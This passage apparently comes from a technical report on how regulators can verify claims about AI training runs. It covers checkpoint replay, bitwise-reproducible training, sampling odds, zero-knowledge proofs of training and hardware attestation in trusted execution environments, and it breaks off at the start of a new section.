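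Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, skipping 5%, 50% or 95% of the data in a segment. The estimate consistently separated honest segments from those with omissions, even though they examined only 1% of the records. The estimate is only an upper limit, so a high value doesn't prove that data was missing, but the verifier can use it to choose which segments to replay.

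Added records are harder to catch, because the verifier can't measure memorisation of a text it doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one of 18 segments, the memorisation test showed nothing unusual. But the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and replaying it with the declared data gave a different result. Both signs appeared whether they added 50% more text of the same kind or only 5% more in the form of computer code. A modest addition confined to a few segments would still escape detection. Choi and colleagues say the method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, so it would help little in checking Anthropic's statement about the pirate libraries.

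Choi and colleagues also take away some of the developer's choices by requiring it to derive the random starting weights and the order of the records from a hash of the dataset. If the developer later presents a dataset with even one record changed, the required order will be completely different and won't match the checkpoints. The new tests add about 1.3% to the computation of the original run, not counting any replay. Choi and colleagues describe the tests as heuristics and don't claim to have proved them secure.

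Their experiments trained language models on most of the data only once or twice, and they expect the tests may need changes for smaller datasets repeated many times, such as the lender's. Nguyen and colleagues studied models closer to the lender's in size, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. Their verifier trained a reference model, compared statistics from the two runs, and replayed random segments. None of the statistical tests they tried could distinguish honest runs from fabricated ones that copied genuine statistics, and only replay caught the fabricated runs. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as one retraining, mostly for the reference model, which the verifier can reuse. The lender's model is small enough that a regulator could instead replay every segment of its training run, using about as much computing as training it once.

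### Two trainers and a referee

If every computer that followed the training procedure produced exactly the same weights, the verifier could set the tolerance to zero. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) describe a way to do this in *Verde*. Most of them work at Gensyn, a company that sells verification technology. Their software library, RepOps, makes different GPUs add numbers in the same order, so that the results match to the last bit.

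If training gives exactly the same result each time, a client can give the same job to two firms and compare the hashes of the final weights. The client accepts the model if the hashes match. If they differ, at least one firm has made an error or cheated, and a referee finds out which firm is at fault without repeating the training.

Each firm sends the referee the hashes of, say, 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. The referee finds the first pair that differ, and the firms rerun only the stretch between that checkpoint and the previous one, saving 20 new checkpoints. Repeating this in a run of 100,000 steps shrinks the disputed stretch to 5,000 steps, then 250, then about 13, then one. The firms then send hashes for every operation in that step, where an operation might be a single matrix multiplication. The referee carries out the first operation on which they disagree and sees who was right.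 The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, and each firm repeats less than 6% of its training.

The result is correct if at least one firm is honest, and altering a single step makes the final hashes differ. But if both firms cheat in the same way, the referee has no dispute to settle. The client also pays for the whole run at least twice, and exact arithmetic is slower. With RepOps, training a language model with about a billion weights took 67% longer on one type of GPU and 374% longer on an older type with less memory. A regulator could reasonably ask a second firm to train the lender's small model, but few developers would agree to do a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars twice.

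### Open-1B

The 2025 version of RepOps worked only when each firm used a single GPU, which ruled out most large models. In September 2026, Gensyn published a language model trained on 48 GPUs, and anyone can replay the training on one device. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, explain how they removed each source of variation. The software adds numbers in a fixed order on every type of chip. It treats extremely small numbers as zero on every chip because Apple's GPUs do so. Each random number depends only on a seed and a position, and the order of the training text doesn't depend on how many GPUs are in use. The 48 GPUs combine their results in a fixed order, which one machine can reproduce by doing each GPU's share in turn.

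Gensyn released the training data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. An auditor loads a checkpoint, replays the steps that follow on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer, and compares hashes. The hashes have to match exactly, so nobody can pass off a change to the data as a rounding error.

The model has 1.61 billion weights. Training it on 400 billion tokens took 80,957 steps and 29.5 days on six machines with eight GPUs each. At the speed standard PyTorch reached in tests on six machines, the same training would have taken about four days. In those tests, Gensyn's system was 6.8 times slower than PyTorch on one machine and 5.2 times slower on six. These figures leave out the hashing, which took about a fifth of the time on six machines, and they compare Gensyn's 8-bit arithmetic with PyTorch's 16-bit. With both at 16 bits, Gensyn's system was 12.2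 times slower on one machine.

A developer that spends $100 million on computing for one model could not accept a fivefold slowdown. It would matter much less to the lender, whose model trains in minutes. A regulator that can use the same chips and software as the developer may not need special arithmetic, since Suliman and colleagues found no error in that case when they used deterministic settings. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights and matched every bit.

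Gensyn has a commercial interest in showing that exact replay is practical, but outsiders can test its main claim by replaying steps themselves. However, the paper calls the RepOps library proprietary. An auditor who uses the library without examining its code can confirm that it gives the same answer twice, but must trust Gensyn that it performs the stated calculation.

### How many steps to check

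Replaying all of Open-1B on one GPU of the type used for training would take more than two years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check a few steps each. A regulator working alone would have to check a sample, and its chance of finding a problem depends mostly on how many steps the developer altered. If it checks s of N steps at random, and k of them were altered, the probability of finding at least one altered step is

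P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a. When k is small compared with N, this is very close to 1 − (1 − s/N)ᵏ. Suppose the lender altered 10 of 100,000 steps and the regulator checks 1,000. The probability is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. To be 95% certain of finding one, the regulator would have to check about 25,900 steps, more than a quarter of the run.

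| Altered steps out of 100,000 | Chance that 1,000 checks find one | Checks needed for 95% certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95,000 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 25,900 |
| 100 | 63% | 2,950 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 300 |

To detect an alteration, the regulator has to rerun the altered steps. Later steps that were run honestly from the altered weights will replay perfectly, even though the alteration still affects them. A developer can also add a lot of data in a few steps. In the main phase of Open-1B's training, 10 steps covered 47 million tokens, enough for several hundred novels. Random checks are therefore good at catching a developer that made up much of its transcript, but can easily miss one that added some forbidden books.

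The table also assumes that the regulator can start at any step, which would require a checkpoint at every step. For a model with 8 billion weights at 32 bits each, 100,000 checkpoints would take up about 3.2 million gigabytes. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the regulator would have to replay whole segments, and 1,000 steps would cover 10 of the 1,000 segments. The chance of finding at least one of the 10 altered steps would still be 9.6% if they were in 10 different segments, but only 1% if they were all in the same segment.

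A regulator can try to improve its chances by first checking steps that seem unusual. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by changes in the loss and by how far the weights moved, then took part of the sample from the top of the list. When they altered the learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each step), this method cut the median audit time by 49% in one test and 67% in another, compared with random checks. But skipped steps rarely looked unusual, and when none of them ranked near the top, the audit took 38% longer. The savings are also somewhat optimistic, because Xia and colleagues chose the sample sizes knowing how many steps they had altered and where those ranked, which a real regulator wouldn't know.

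However the regulator chooses its sample, the developer must not be able to predict it or change the transcript afterwards. In *OVIG* (2026), the developer publishes a commitment to its checkpoints before the random draw. Xia and colleagues propose taking the random numbers from a public source after the developer has sealed its records, so that neither side can influence the choice.

### What the verifier has to see

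Replay requires a lot of disclosure. For every segment it checks, the regulator needs the weights, the training records, the code and the settings. It also needs the training program's internal state, such as its running averages of past updates, because the next step depends on it. Xia and colleagues assume an auditor who may inspect all of this. In Verde, both firms and the referee have the training data, and for Open-1B, Gensyn published everything. It could do so because the model was trained on public text, but a lender can't publish its borrowers' records.

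Jia and colleagues suggest that the prover reveal only the records in the segments that the verifier picks, having published hashes of all the records beforehand. This helps if the model sees each record once. If training passes over the data E times, with S steps in each pass, and the verifier replays Q segments of k steps from each pass, it can expect to see a share of the records equal to

1 − (1 − Qk/S)ᴱ

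Their image classifier trained for 200 passes over its data, with 390 steps per pass. A verifier that replayed one 12-step segment per pass would see 3% of the images after the first pass and 99.8% by the end. A small lending model might also pass over its data many times, so the regulator would end up with nearly all the borrowers' records and could count the women itself.

Shavit proposed running the checks on a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer would give the regulator only hashes and load the real data and weights onto the cluster. The regulator would learn whether the transcript passed without seeing its contents. Nobody had built such a cluster when he wrote, and it would need hardware that could reproduce the developer's training, which could be difficult if the developer uses chips of its own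 design. Cryptographic proofs and protected processors are other ways to keep the data hidden. No form of replay covers training runs that the developer doesn't declare.

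## Can training be proved without showing the data or the model?

To replay a training run, the regulator has to see the weights and a good share of the records. A zero-knowledge proof lets the lender convince the regulator that it followed the stated recipe without showing either. The lender runs a program that turns its training run into a proof, and the regulator runs a second, much faster program that accepts or rejects the proof. Neither side has to trust a chip maker or the outside servers that secret sharing relies on.

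Three properties define a zero-knowledge proof:

- **Completeness.** If the claim is true and both sides follow the procedure, the regulator accepts.
- **Soundness.** If the claim is false, the regulator rejects it whatever the lender does, except with negligible probability.
- **Zero knowledge.** The regulator learns only that the claim is true. More exactly, a program with no access to the secrets could produce messages that nobody can feasibly tell apart from the real ones, so the regulator can't work out anything from the real ones that it couldn't have worked out alone.

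For training, the claim is that this committed model is the output of this algorithm on this committed dataset. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, write this as a relation between public and secret values. The two commitments c_M and c_D and the program Train are public. The model M, the dataset D and the random numbers r and s inside the commitments are secret. With hashes as commitments, the proof shows that

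c_M = h(r‖M), c_D = h(s‖D) and M = Train(D)

This proof needs a stronger form of soundness, called knowledge soundness, under which a lender can pass only if it has such a model and dataset. Proving that they exist would not be enough, because in theory countless files share any given hash, even though nobody can find two of them. Train also has to fix the random seed, or the same data could produce many different models.

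The lender can then prove a second statement about the same commitment, for example that 48% of the records committed to in c_D belong to women. The regulator can link the two proofs through c_D, as it would link signed records through a hash. Neither proof shows that the lender chose its dataset honestly.

### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

The regulator gains little if checking a proof takes as long as training. Most of the work in training a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, and a test devised by the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds in the 1970s shows how to check a product with less work than computing it. Suppose the lender says that A times B is C, where a semicolon separates the rows:

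A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

The regulator picks a short list of numbers r, say (1, 1). It multiplies B by r to get (11, 15), then multiplies A by that result to get (41, 93). It also multiplies C by r, which gives (41, 93). The two answers always match if C is correct. If the lender had put 51 in the last place, C times r would be (41, 94), and the regulator would know that C was wrong.

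The lender must not be able to predict r. If it knew that r would be (1, 1), it could change the bottom row of C to 44 and 49, and the two errors would cancel. With r = (1, 2), the correct bottom row gives 143 and the altered one gives 142. In general, the regulator misses errors e₁ and e₂ in a row only if e₁r₁ + e₂r₂ = 0. If e₂ isn't zero, only one value of r₂ makes this true for any given r₁. A regulator that picks each number at random from p possibilities therefore accepts a wrong product with probability at most 1/p.

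Multiplying two n × n matrices the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, while the test takes 3n². In this small example, the test takes more multiplications, 12 instead of 8. For n = 4,096, a common size in language models, it takes about 50 million instead of 69 billion.

### From one product to a whole network

Freivalds' test requires the regulator to have all three matrices. The sumcheck protocol needs only a few values, and it works for any long sum, including the sums that make up a matrix product. The last entry of C, for instance, is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. If w is 0 for the first term and 1 for the second, the left-hand factor is 3 + w and the right-hand factor is 6 + 2w, so both terms are values of one formula:

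g(w) = (3 + w)(6 + 2w) = 18 + 12w + 2w²

The lender sends g, and the regulator checks that g(0) + g(1) = 50. The regulator then picks a random number, say 5, and checks that g(5), which is 128, equals the product of the two factors at 5, 8 × 16. A lender that claimed the entry was 51 would have to send a different formula, such as 18 + 13w + 2w². This formula gives 133 at 5 instead of 128, so the regulator catches the lender. Two different quadratic formulas can agree at no more than two points, so the lender goes undetected only if the regulator picks one of them.

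Checking a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds like this one, since each round halves what remains to be checked. The arithmetic is done in a finite field, which consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime and every result is the remainder after division by p. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives the chance of accepting a false sum as at most n·d/p, where n is the number of rounds and d is the highest power in the formula. Many systems use a p of about 2²⁵⁴. With 12 rounds and a formula that uses squares (d = 2), the chance is below one in 10⁷⁵, compared with the 5% false acceptance rate that Duddu and colleagues allowed.

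At the end of the last round, the regulator still needs the value of each factor at a random point. If a factor comes from the weights or the training records, the lender reveals that one value and proves that it agrees with the commitment. If the factor is the output of an earlier layer of the network, its value becomes a new claim, which another sumcheck reduces to a claim about the layer before. This repeats until the remaining claims are about the committed weights and data. Training also involves a backward pass, which computes how much each weight contributed to the error, and a step that updates the weights. Both consist largely of matrix products, so the same method covers them.

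Other steps in a network aren't sums of products. A common one replaces every negative number with zero. For these, the two sides agree on a public table of all permitted inputs and outputs, and the lender uses a lookup argument to prove that every pair it used is in the table. Suppose each pair is packed into one number, the table contains 1, 4 and 9, and the lender secretly used 4, 4 and 9. For a random β that the regulator picks,

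1/(β+4) + 1/(β+4) + 1/(β+9) = 0/(β+1) + 2/(β+4) + 1/(β+9)

The left side has a term for each secret value, and the right side has one for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times the lender used that entry. If the lender had used a 5, no choice of counts would make the two sides equal for more than a few values of β. Both sides are sums, so the lender can prove them equal with a sumcheck.

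Plain sumcheck reveals some values, so zero-knowledge versions send commitments to them instead. The lender can also derive the random challenges by hashing its own earlier messages, because it can't control the hash's output. The proof is then a file that the regulator, three auditors and forty client banks can each check without contacting the lender.

### Early systems, 2023 and 2024

The first practical systems are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how quickly the computation needed for a proof grows with the size of the model. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) introduced the formal definition of these proofs and tested them on logistic regression, a simple model that gives each feature of a record one weight. The 4-gigabyte dataset had 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. The prover needed close to an hour for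 work that depended only on the data, and under 10 minutes more once there was a model. The verifier needed about half a minute. A lender with 100,000 records and a logistic regression model could have used a proof like this three years ago.

Neural networks were much harder. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, reported proofs that took under a second per training step. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, presented Kaizen, which also combines the proofs of all steps into one. That proof stays at 1.36 megabytes and takes about a tenth of a second to check, however long the training run. They tested it on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, using batches of 16 images. The preprint reported 22 minutes of proving per step, and Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite a later figure of about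 15 minutes. At that speed, proving one pass over 50,000 images, or 3,125 steps, would take about 33 days, and developers usually make many passes.

Other systems prove that training was differentially private. The proof has to show that at every step the program limited each record's influence and added the declared amount of random noise. It also has to stop the prover from choosing the noise, since the prover could choose zeros. Liang and colleagues put the time for a 2024 system at around 100 hours on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews another system, VeriDP, which takes between 0.34 and 8.5 seconds per record on a single processor core, for networks of up to 11.2 million weights. At those rates, proving one pass over the lender's 100,000 records would take between 9 hours and 10 days.

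ZkAudit, also from 2024, addressed a different problem, which is that a regulator often doesn't know at the time of training what it will want to ask. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe its commit-then-query design. The developer first publishes commitments to its dataset and weights, with a proof that training on the dataset produced the weights. An auditor can later ask for the result of any calculation on the data or the model, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that it used the committed files. If the regulator learned that lenders were skewing their data by outcome, it could ask for the share of women among defaulted loans, and the lender, having already committed to its dataset, could not swap in a better one. The computationally demanding proof of training has to be made only once. The design assumes that the developer will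 answer, and each answer reveals a little more about the data.

### Proofs for the models lenders use

Many lenders use gradient-boosted decision trees rather than neural networks for loan decisions. These trees often do better on ordinary tables of data. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether an applicant's income is below 20,000, to reach a score. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it, and adds up their scores. Melissaris and colleagues, two of whom work at JPMorgan, produced the first proof of training for XGBoost, the best-known program of this kind. One of their three test datasets concerned credit defaults.

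ZKBoost checks the finished model instead of repeating the training inside the proof. XGBoost grows each tree from the top, trying many possible questions at each branch and sorting the records as it goes, and hiding that sorting from the verifier takes a lot of computation. Because the prover already has the finished trees, the proof can run every record through them and add up the totals at each branch from the bottom. It then checks that no other question would have reduced the error more and that each final score matches the records that reached it. Melissaris and colleagues prove that a model passes these checks if and only if XGBoost would have produced it. The trees can also be checked in parallel, although XGBoost has to build them one after another.

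No earlier system covered XGBoost, so the comparison used a version of ZKBoost adapted to random forests, a simpler combination of trees. That version was 3 to 6 times faster than Sparrow, the closest earlier system. But to use ZKBoost, a lender would have to train with fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of decimal places, and group each feature into ranges of equal width, which some production versions of XGBoost don't do. ZKBoost's accuracy stayed within 1% of the standard program's. The verifier also has to exchange messages with the lender, so a client bank that wanted the same assurance would need its own session or would have to trust the regulator's.

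Melissaris and colleagues also found security gaps in earlier proofs of training and inference (running a finished model). One arises because numbers wrap around in a finite field. In a field of size 101, for example, 60 + 60 is 19, so a cheating prover could pass a check it should fail by choosing large intermediate values whose total wraps around to a small number. ZKBoost prevents this by also proving that every value stays within its permitted range. Xia and colleagues found a different flaw in a reworked version of the public code for zkLLM, a system for proofs of inference: the verifier still accepted a proof after they had changed the model's weights. The mathematical guarantee applies only to the statement the program encodes, so someone the regulator trusts has to read the program.

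### Fine-tuning a language model

The largest models in proofs of training are language models, but those proofs cover only a light form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved single training steps, each on one piece of text, for six models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Proving a step took 122 to 249 seconds on one GPU, and computing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. If a developer had to repeat both for every text, proving fine-tuning on 1,000 texts would take 3 to 9 days.

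*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step and, like Kaizen, folds the steps into one proof. The proof also covers a signed list of data sources and licences, with limits on how much of each source the developer may use. But Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from a better method.

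| System | What it proved | Proving time | Size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | Logistic regression on 262,144 records | About 70 minutes for the whole run, plus preparation in advance | A fraction of the 4 GB dataset | About half a minute |
| Kaizen, 2024 | VGG-11, 10 million weights | 15 to 22 minutes per step of 16 images | 1.36 MB | 0.1 seconds |
| Liao and colleagues, 2025 | LoRA on models of 3 to 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes per one-text step, plus 3 to 9 minutes for commitments | 136 to 233 MB (commitments) | 1.9 to 3.7 seconds |
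| Akgül and colleagues, 2025 | LoRA on a model of unreported size | 17 to 31 seconds per step | 4 to 6 MB | Under 0.2 seconds |

### Why rounding causes trouble

GPUs train with rounded (floating-point) numbers, which can make Freivalds' test fail even when the answer is right. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and the regulator picks r = (31, 49) for the matrices above. For the second row, multiplying by B and then A gives 1,350 + 2,440 = 3,790, while multiplying by C gives 1,330 + 2,450 = 3,780. To avoid rejecting an honest lender, the regulator must tolerate a difference of 10, but then it would also accept a C whose last entry was 50.1. *A note on "achieving security, robust cheating resistance, and high-efficiency..."* (2016) pointed out this fault in a scheme for checking matrix products computed by a cloud company.

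Proof systems avoid the problem by using fixed-point arithmetic, which turns every number into a whole number, so that 3.14 becomes 314, and calculates exactly. But Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the proof then covers a different calculation from the one the GPU performed. A lender can get around this by training in fixed-point from the start and deploying that model. To do the same, the developer of a large language model would have to give up the arithmetic its chips are designed for. Its model might also perform worse. Fixed-point arithmetic and other approximations made Akgül and colleagues' model 2% to 3% worse on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

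Exact arithmetic is also slow on this hardware. AI chips are built to multiply 8- or 16-bit numbers, but many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits, so each multiplication requires many smaller ones. The prover must also account for every intermediate value in the calculation. Xia and colleagues note that proving one LoRA step for a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the program handles one layer at a time.

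In November 2026, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, showed that exact arithmetic isn't necessary in principle. The subtitle of their paper is "Interactive Proofs for Wizards", the wizards being parties that calculate with floating-point numbers. Let z be the exact result of a calculation and y the result that the prover claims. The theorem uses two limits, Δ₀ and a larger one, Δ:

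- if |y − z| ≤ Δ₀, the verifier always accepts an honest prover;
- if |y − z| > Δ, the verifier rejects with high probability, whatever the prover does.

It guarantees nothing about errors between the two limits. A verifier that tolerates rounding lets a cheating prover deviate slightly in every round, and the prover could use these deviations to shrink a large error until it fell within the tolerance. Bitan and colleagues had already solved this problem for a single sumcheck. Das and colleagues extended the solution to calculations with many layers. They set the tolerances by working backwards from the input, so that a large error in the output stays too large to accept at every layer.

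This is a theoretical result, and several obstacles stand between it and a proof of training. It covers calculations made of additions and multiplications, so other steps need an approximation. The zero-knowledge version requires messages nearly in proportion to the secret input, which for training would include the whole dataset. It may also need extremely precise numbers. The number of bits that Das and colleagues show to be sufficient grows roughly as

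L · log S · log(L · log S / ε)

where L is the number of layers of operations, S is the total number of operations, ε is the allowed chance of accepting a false claim, and the logarithms are to base 2. For 100 layers, a trillion operations and an ε of 1%, this comes to about 74,000 bits if the constant factor that the formula leaves out is 1. GPUs usually train with 16. Fewer bits may turn out to be enough.

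The theorem is also hard to apply to a long training run, because it is about closeness to the exact result, and rounding errors as large as those Jia and colleagues measured over a full run could leave an honest developer's final weights far from that result. The developer would have to prove short stretches of training between committed checkpoints, as in replay, and the verifier would have to choose a tolerance for each stretch.

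### The gap to a large language model

The largest training proofs in Xia and colleagues' review, from November 2026, cover single LoRA steps on models with 13 billion weights. Proofs of inference have covered larger models. *Sable*, from the same month, discusses Anthropic's FlashProve, which handled a model with 400.7 billion weights. Proving a full training run for a model of that size is a much bigger task.

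According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, training Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 GPUs and cost $60 million to $120 million. If each GPU can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and the run used 40% of that, training took about 67 days. Proving a training step with Liao and colleagues' system takes roughly 1,000 times as long as running it. If the same ratio held for full training on the same chips, the proof would take about 184 years and cost about $100 billion. A developer could shorten the time by proving different steps in parallel on more GPUs, but that wouldn't reduce the cost.

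The ratio is the weakest assumption. When Xia and colleagues measured the same system, they got a ratio as high as 11,100 for a model with 7 billion weights. That implies an ordinary training step took 23 milliseconds, but a step of that size should take at least 180 milliseconds at the GPU's top speed. The true ratio was therefore probably no more than about 1,400. Measured proving times lead to a similar total. Proving a step on 2,048 tokens with a model of 13 billion weights took 327 seconds on one GPU, or 0.16 seconds per token. A model 31 times larger would need about 5 seconds per token. That step used LoRA, which skips part of the backward pass, so full training would need about 7.5 seconds per token. For Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens, that is 3.7 million GPU-years, or about 226 years on 16,384 GPUs. Both estimates depend on one proof system, and other estimates are higher. Peigné-Lefebvre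 and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that proving would multiply the cost of training by 500,000.

Proving would have to become 10,000 times more efficient for its overhead to fall from 1,000 times the computation of training to a tenth of it. Faster chips for individual operations won't achieve this alone. Xia and colleagues describe a design that made sumcheck about 8 times faster but the whole proof at most 1.64 times faster, because other work then took up most of the time. They also made four improvements to zkLLM's software, which reduced the total time from 29.1 seconds to 29.0.

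A developer could instead commit to every step during training and prove only the steps that an auditor picks afterwards. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a system that would do this and check the GPU's actual floating-point operations by encoding the rounding rules in the proof. They estimate that it would add 2% to 10% to the developer's training costs and could be ready in about three years, but nobody has built it. They list a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a million weights as an unsolved problem, although Kaizen had handled 10 million weights using fixed-point arithmetic. As with replay, checking only a sample of steps can miss changes to the others. If proving a step takes 1,000 times as much compute as running it, proving one step in 10,000 adds 10% to the compute needed for training, and a developer that altered 100 steps would have a 1% chance of being caught.

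Some researchers don't prove the individual training steps. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, prove that the finished model is close to the best possible one for the committed data, so the work of proving doesn't grow with the number of steps. This works for models such as logistic regression, which have a single best solution, but not for neural networks. Liang and colleagues prove only how well a committed language model does on texts the auditor chooses, so their proof gives no evidence about its training data.

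A ratio of 1,000 is much less of an obstacle for the lender. If its small network trains in five minutes, the proof would take about three and a half days. Xia and colleagues measured ratios of 92 and 143 for differentially private training on very small networks. At a ratio of 100, the lender's proof would take about eight hours. A lender that retrains its model once a quarter could wait for either proof.

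## Can the computer's own hardware vouch for what it ran?

The lender can train its model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the processor. The hardware then signs a record of which program ran there and what that program reported. Producing this record takes a few hundredths of a second, while a zero-knowledge proof of the same training run might take from eight hours to three and a half days. To rely on the record, however, the regulator has to trust the company that made the lender's processor.

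A TEE isolates what runs inside it from the rest of the computer. An operating system can normally read and change anything in a program's memory, but not if the program runs in a TEE, even if the lender's own administrators control the operating system. Intel makes two kinds of TEE. SGX protects one program, in an area called an enclave, while TDX protects a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. AMD's counterpart to TDX is called SEV-SNP.

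### What a quote contains

When a program starts in an SGX enclave, the processor hashes the enclave's initial memory, which includes the program. This hash is the measurement, m. Later, the running program can hand over a short piece of data of its own, u, such as the hash of a result. A special enclave supplied by Intel then signs both, producing a quote:

quote = Sign(sk, m ‖ u ‖ s)

Here, s is status information, such as version numbers and whether the enclave was in debugging mode, which switches off much of the protection. The secret key sk is meant to stay inside the protected hardware, and Intel certifies the matching public key. Intel's certificate is the root of trust, meaning that the regulator accepts it without further evidence and everything else in the quote depends on it.

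The certificate and the signature show the regulator that a genuine Intel processor produced the quote. The regulator then compares m with the hash of a program that it, or somebody it trusts, has read. The meaning of u depends entirely on that program. If the program supplies only the hashes of results it has just computed, the regulator can conclude that u is the hash of a real result. A program that supplies whatever the lender types in would also produce a genuine quote, but the quote would be worthless as evidence.

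### Laminator's training record

Duddu and colleagues built Laminator from four SGX enclaves. One works out the make-up of a dataset, one trains a model, one tests it and one answers individual queries. Each hashes what it reads and what it produces. The training enclave takes the dataset D, the architecture A and the training settings T, and does two things:

M ← Train(D, A, T)

σ = Sign(sk, "PoT" ‖ h(M) ‖ h(A) ‖ h(D) ‖ h(T))

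"PoT" stands for proof of training. The label stops anyone from passing the record off as a different kind, such as an accuracy record, which also contains the hashes of a model and a dataset. In practice, the enclave writes its results into a short text and puts the hash of that text into the quote as u.

A dishonest lender could try to swap the data file after the enclave has hashed it but before training begins. Laminator prevents this by hashing each file while copying it into protected memory and training on that copy. The lender could also edit the training program to report false hashes. But the measurement covers the program, PyTorch and the other program files the enclave uses, so any edit would change m.

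The lender could also write its own enclave that reports "81%" without testing anything. Intel's hardware would sign that quote too, because it signs for any program. The regulator's software therefore needs a list of approved measurements, with a template of the claims each enclave may make. It would then reject the enclave the lender wrote, as well as an accuracy figure from the enclave that only counts records.

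The software then merges the accepted records into a model card, in the format that Hugging Face uses, and names the card with the model's hash. Duddu and colleagues call the result a verifiable property card. The term also covers datasheets and inference cards, a new type of document that ties one output to its model and input. Only the parts that a program has computed become verifiable. The lender would still write the description of the model's intended use, and the regulator would have to trust that description.

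Adding a new claim, such as the share of defaulted loans that were made to women, requires a short Python script and someone trusted to approve it. A zero-knowledge proof of the same claim would require someone to translate the calculation into a form the proof system can handle.

### How long the records take

Duddu and colleagues timed Laminator on census records, photographs of faces and film reviews:

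| Record | Extra time, compared with the same work in an enclave without records |
|---|---|
| Make-up of a dataset | 0.36% to 2.05% |
| Training | at most 0.32% |
| Accuracy | at most 0.35% |
| One answer, with its own quote | 39.6% to 3,955% |
| One answer, signed with a key kept in the enclave | 17% to 117% |

Producing a quote took about 17 to 32 milliseconds, whatever the task. Preparing the census data and training on it took about 11 seconds, so the quote added very little to the total time. A single answer from the smaller census model took less than a millisecond, and the quote made it about 40 times slower.

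As a remedy, the enclave can create a signing key pair when it starts, get one quote that covers the public key, and then sign the answers itself. Duddu and colleagues report an overhead of 0.17% to 1.17% for this approach, but their timings give 17% to 117%. The enclave could also get one quote for a whole batch of answers, which would suit a lender that processes its applications overnight.

The percentages exclude enclave start-up time. In an early version of the work, *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), start-up took about 36 seconds, training a small image classifier took 514 seconds, and producing the record took 5 milliseconds. If a lender's training took 11 seconds, start-up would take longer than everything else combined, but the whole job would still finish in under a minute.

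The largest model in the Laminator tests had 14.7 million weights. Training it on about 12,000 small photographs took nearly 11 hours, because SGX enclaves run on ordinary processors without a GPU. That is fast enough for the lender's small network but far too slow for a language model.

### Language models on a protected GPU

In PAL\*M, Chantasantitam and colleagues replace the enclave with a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX and connect it to an NVIDIA H100, a GPU with its own TEE. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how the GPU establishes its identity. NVIDIA fuses a key into each chip, and the chip runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The GPU and the virtual machine agree on an encryption key before they start work, so the host computer that carries their messages can't read them or alter them unnoticed.

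A record then comes about as follows:

1. The host starts the virtual machine, and Intel's TDX software measures it.
2. The initiator, the party requesting the evidence, names an operation and sends the inputs and a challenge.
3. The virtual machine hashes the inputs, runs the operation on the processor and the GPU, and hashes the outputs. It also collects a signed token that describes the GPU's configuration.
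4. The processor puts the measurements and hashes into a report and adds a code that only someone with its internal secret key could compute.
5. The host passes the report to Intel's signing enclave, which checks the code and signs the quote.

The host handles the report between the last two steps, but the code prevents the host from changing it. If the lender had used an ordinary GPU, there would be no valid token, and the regulator would notice. The challenge is usually based on the time, because the verifier may not be involved yet during training. For single answers, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that verifiers publish random challenges that soon expire, so that a prover can't run the model many times and pick the answer it prefers.

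They also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for ways to attack a protocol, and proved that no attacker of the kind they assume could forge a record. The proof assumes the processor's protections work and treats the virtual machine and the GPU as a single trusted unit, so it covers the protocol's messages but not the chips. Outsiders can't easily check the chips. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieced the GPU's design together from incomplete sources. It found only one open-source component, the driver module that runs in the operating system's kernel, and had to speculate about some of the others.

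### A fingerprint that ignores order

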